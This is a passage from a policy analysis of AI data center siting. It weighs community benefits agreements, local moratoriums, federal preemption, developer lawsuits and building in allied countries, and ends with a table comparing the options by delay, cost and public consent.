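A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a town money, jobs, or limits on noise and water use. Because it is a contract, the town can enforce it after construction, which it usually can't do with promises made at a public meeting. Negotiations may take months, but they can run alongside permit reviews and the wait for power.

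Saline Township, Michigan, got payments from a data center developer only after the developer sued. The township board had refused to rezone farmland for the project in September 2025, and the township settled the next month. The developer agreed to pay about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local needs. The site is supposed to use 1.4 gigawatts. If the Carnegie model's cost of delay scales up with size, $14 million is about what the owner would lose by opening half a day late. Protests continued after the settlement, perhaps because residents saw the money as compensation for a decision they had lost.

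Leaving out binding commitments can also cause delays. In Pine Island, Minnesota, an environmental group sued, saying the review never studied the project's effects and contained no binding commitments to reduce them. A court temporarily blocked work due to begin in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom*.

A draft bill from Senator Edward Markey's office, *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, would make federal reviewers consider whether a developer has signed a community benefits agreement. But no one has shown that such agreements reduce cancellations, and towns that get generous terms may have been more welcoming from the start.

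### A pause with an end date

*Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that one year is the most common length among the 126 local moratoriums in a University of Virginia research group's database. Local governments adopted at least 196 moratoriums from June to August, so many should expire in the summer of 2027. It will then be clearer how many communities used the time to write rules and how many simply extended the ban.

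Towns don't have to write their rules from scratch. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) points to recommendations that Cuyahoga County, Ohio, published in May 2026, including tips for spotting a data center behind a vague application for a "light industrial" building. A town that adapts existing rules may need only a few months.

A pause makes up for lost time only if it lets more data centers open or speeds up later ones. Suppose ten equal data centers are ready to start, and opponents would stop four of them without new rules. After a one-year pause, 7.5 of the ten would have to open to provide as much computing by the end of the fifth year as the other six would have provided without a pause. The number would be 6.7 after a six-month pause and ten after a two-year pause. With a longer pause, even all ten could not make up the difference by then.

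A pause is harder to justify where opposition is weak. If opponents would have stopped only one project in ten, the new rules would have to save every such project to make up for even a six-month pause.

Faster approvals are the other way to recover the time. If developers propose projects at a steady rate and start all the delayed ones when a one-year pause ends, those projects lose six months on average. Rules that save three months on each later project would make up for that in two years. This assumes utilities and builders can handle the whole backlog at once.

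An open-ended moratorium has to achieve the same things, but its benefits must make up for a delay of unknown length. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would give the industry a strong reason to support AI safeguards, because construction could not resume without them, whereas companies facing a one-year pause can wait for it to end. But the bill would also give people who want no data centers a reason to block the safeguards. The AI Now Institute wants a national moratorium with a time limit, during which states and towns would write their own rules.

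New York's pause, which has an expected length but no deadline, falls between the two types. A firm end date, with an automatic return to normal permitting, would make the delay much more predictable. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who helped write BAAJA, opposes moratoriums for another reason. He argues in E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* that they push projects to "the communities with the least ability to push back."

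### Going around a local refusal

A federal law could in principle preempt, or override, hundreds of local bans at once, so developers wouldn't have to fight each one. BAAJA doesn't do this. Data centers typically don't need federal permits, so Hunter expects states and local governments to keep most of the power over them.

FERC has also declined to take over the process of connecting large customers to interstate lines. Wright had argued that it had authority over these connections, but in June 2026 the commissioners voted unanimously to leave the process to the states, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge*. Agreeing with Wright would still not have given them power over zoning.

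State legislatures could override local bans, as some have done for housing. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to do so for data centers because they are so unpopular. The Cato Institute, which opposes moratoriums, calls a federal one an "extraordinary reach" into decisions about individual plots of land. That objection applies equally to a federal law that forces towns to accept data centers.

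Attempts to limit local power can also unite opponents. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* describes how the environmental group organized against a bill that would have limited which courts could hear certain cases. The bill was headed for a committee vote within two days, and the group says its coalition stopped it. Earthjustice is describing its own success, but its account suggests that rushing such a law can backfire.

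Federal land offers a narrower way around local opposition. BAAJA, a new law, applies to projects that need federal permits or use federal land or money. Courts could previously halt such a project if the government had not properly studied its environmental effects, but the law now prevents this, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill* (2026). That could save years in states such as Utah, where the federal government owns much of the land. It would not have helped Digital Gateway, which was on private land and lost under state and county rules.

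It is too early to tell whether the law will speed up any data center. Tribes and conservation groups opposed the law, partly because they feared for sacred sites and endangered species. People who can no longer stop a project in court may put more effort into elections and ballot measures.

Developers are also suing over moratoriums, with varying success.

| Place | Restriction | Developer's case | Status in the latest reports |
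|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | Moratorium | The county exceeded its powers | County repealed it in June 2026 and adopted approval rules |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | 12-month moratorium | The developer already had the right to build a 750-megawatt project | Filed in state court |
| Monroe Township, New Jersey | Ban | Violations of equal protection and free speech; seeks $300 million | Moved to federal court |
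| Imperial County, California | Moratorium | Seeks to lift the moratorium | Judge skeptical of the moratorium, but no ruling |

Facing a federal lawsuit, Hill County repealed its blanket pause within about ten days. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), thinks this supports the developer's claim that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects, but warns that the new rules may still be onerous. County authority matters across the state because almost half of the data centers planned in Texas are outside city limits, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

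Other states give counties more power, so the result may not apply there. The North Carolina developer argues instead that it had spent $11 million and acquired a right to build before the county acted (North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026)). The New Jersey township faces a claim that could be ruinous for a small government (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026)).

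In Imperial County, residents are collecting signatures for a referendum to ban data centers outright, according to Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze*. The developer could win in court and still face a stricter ban. The lawsuit may not have caused the campaign, since residents were already fighting a very large project.

### Building in allied countries

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose that the United States lead a loose coalition of democracies that build AI infrastructure together. Members would fast-track one another's investments, cooperate on scarce supplies such as critical minerals, and share safety research and incident-reporting standards. The aim is to keep most of the world's compute in democracies rather than to speed up AI everywhere.

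Building abroad would add possible sites, but in most of them construction takes longer than in a welcoming American state. Moving a project abroad saves time only if a refusal would delay it even longer in the United States. The European Union received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories" in June 2025, but a year later no construction had begun.

The Gulf states build faster and can override local opposition. But they generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. They are also exposed to Iranian attacks.

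Security is the main reason to keep some AI work in the United States. The Institute for Progress argues that American intelligence agencies can better protect models developed there, and that a thief can run a stolen model for much less than it cost to train. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recommends deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It might be sensible to train the most advanced models in the United States and run ordinary customer services in allied countries.

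American companies would keep some control abroad, because host countries would still depend on them for new models and on foreign suppliers for chips. Residents of those countries might not be any happier with the arrangement, and opponents have already taken data centers to court in Ireland.

### The options compared

| Option | Effect on time | Who bears the cost | Effect on consent |
|---|---|---|---|
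| Rates that cover grid upgrades | Little delay once in force; may shorten queues | Data centers | Should reduce anger over bills; **not measured** |
| On-site or newly contracted power | Can save years if equipment and permits are available | Data centers; neighbors of gas plants | Mixed |
| Flexible connection | Could save years; **no large-scale results** | Data centers | **Not measured** |
| Community agreements | Months, often alongside other reviews | Developers | **No good comparison** |
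| One-year pause to write rules | Up to a year lost | Developers and towns that lose tax revenue | Depends on the rules; **too early to judge** |
| Open-ended moratorium | No limit on the delay | Developers, their customers and host towns | Pleases opponents but may discourage compromise; **untested nationally** |
| Federal preemption | Could save years | Residents who lose their say | Probably harmful; **untested** |
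| Federal land | Could avoid long court delays; **too early to judge** | Nearby residents and tribes | Probably harmful; **not measured** |
| Lawsuits against moratoriums | Days in Hill County; unresolved elsewhere | Developers and local taxpayers | May prompt stricter bans; **not measured** |
| Building in allied countries | Usually slower than in a welcoming American state | The United States loses jobs and some control | Moves the dispute abroad |
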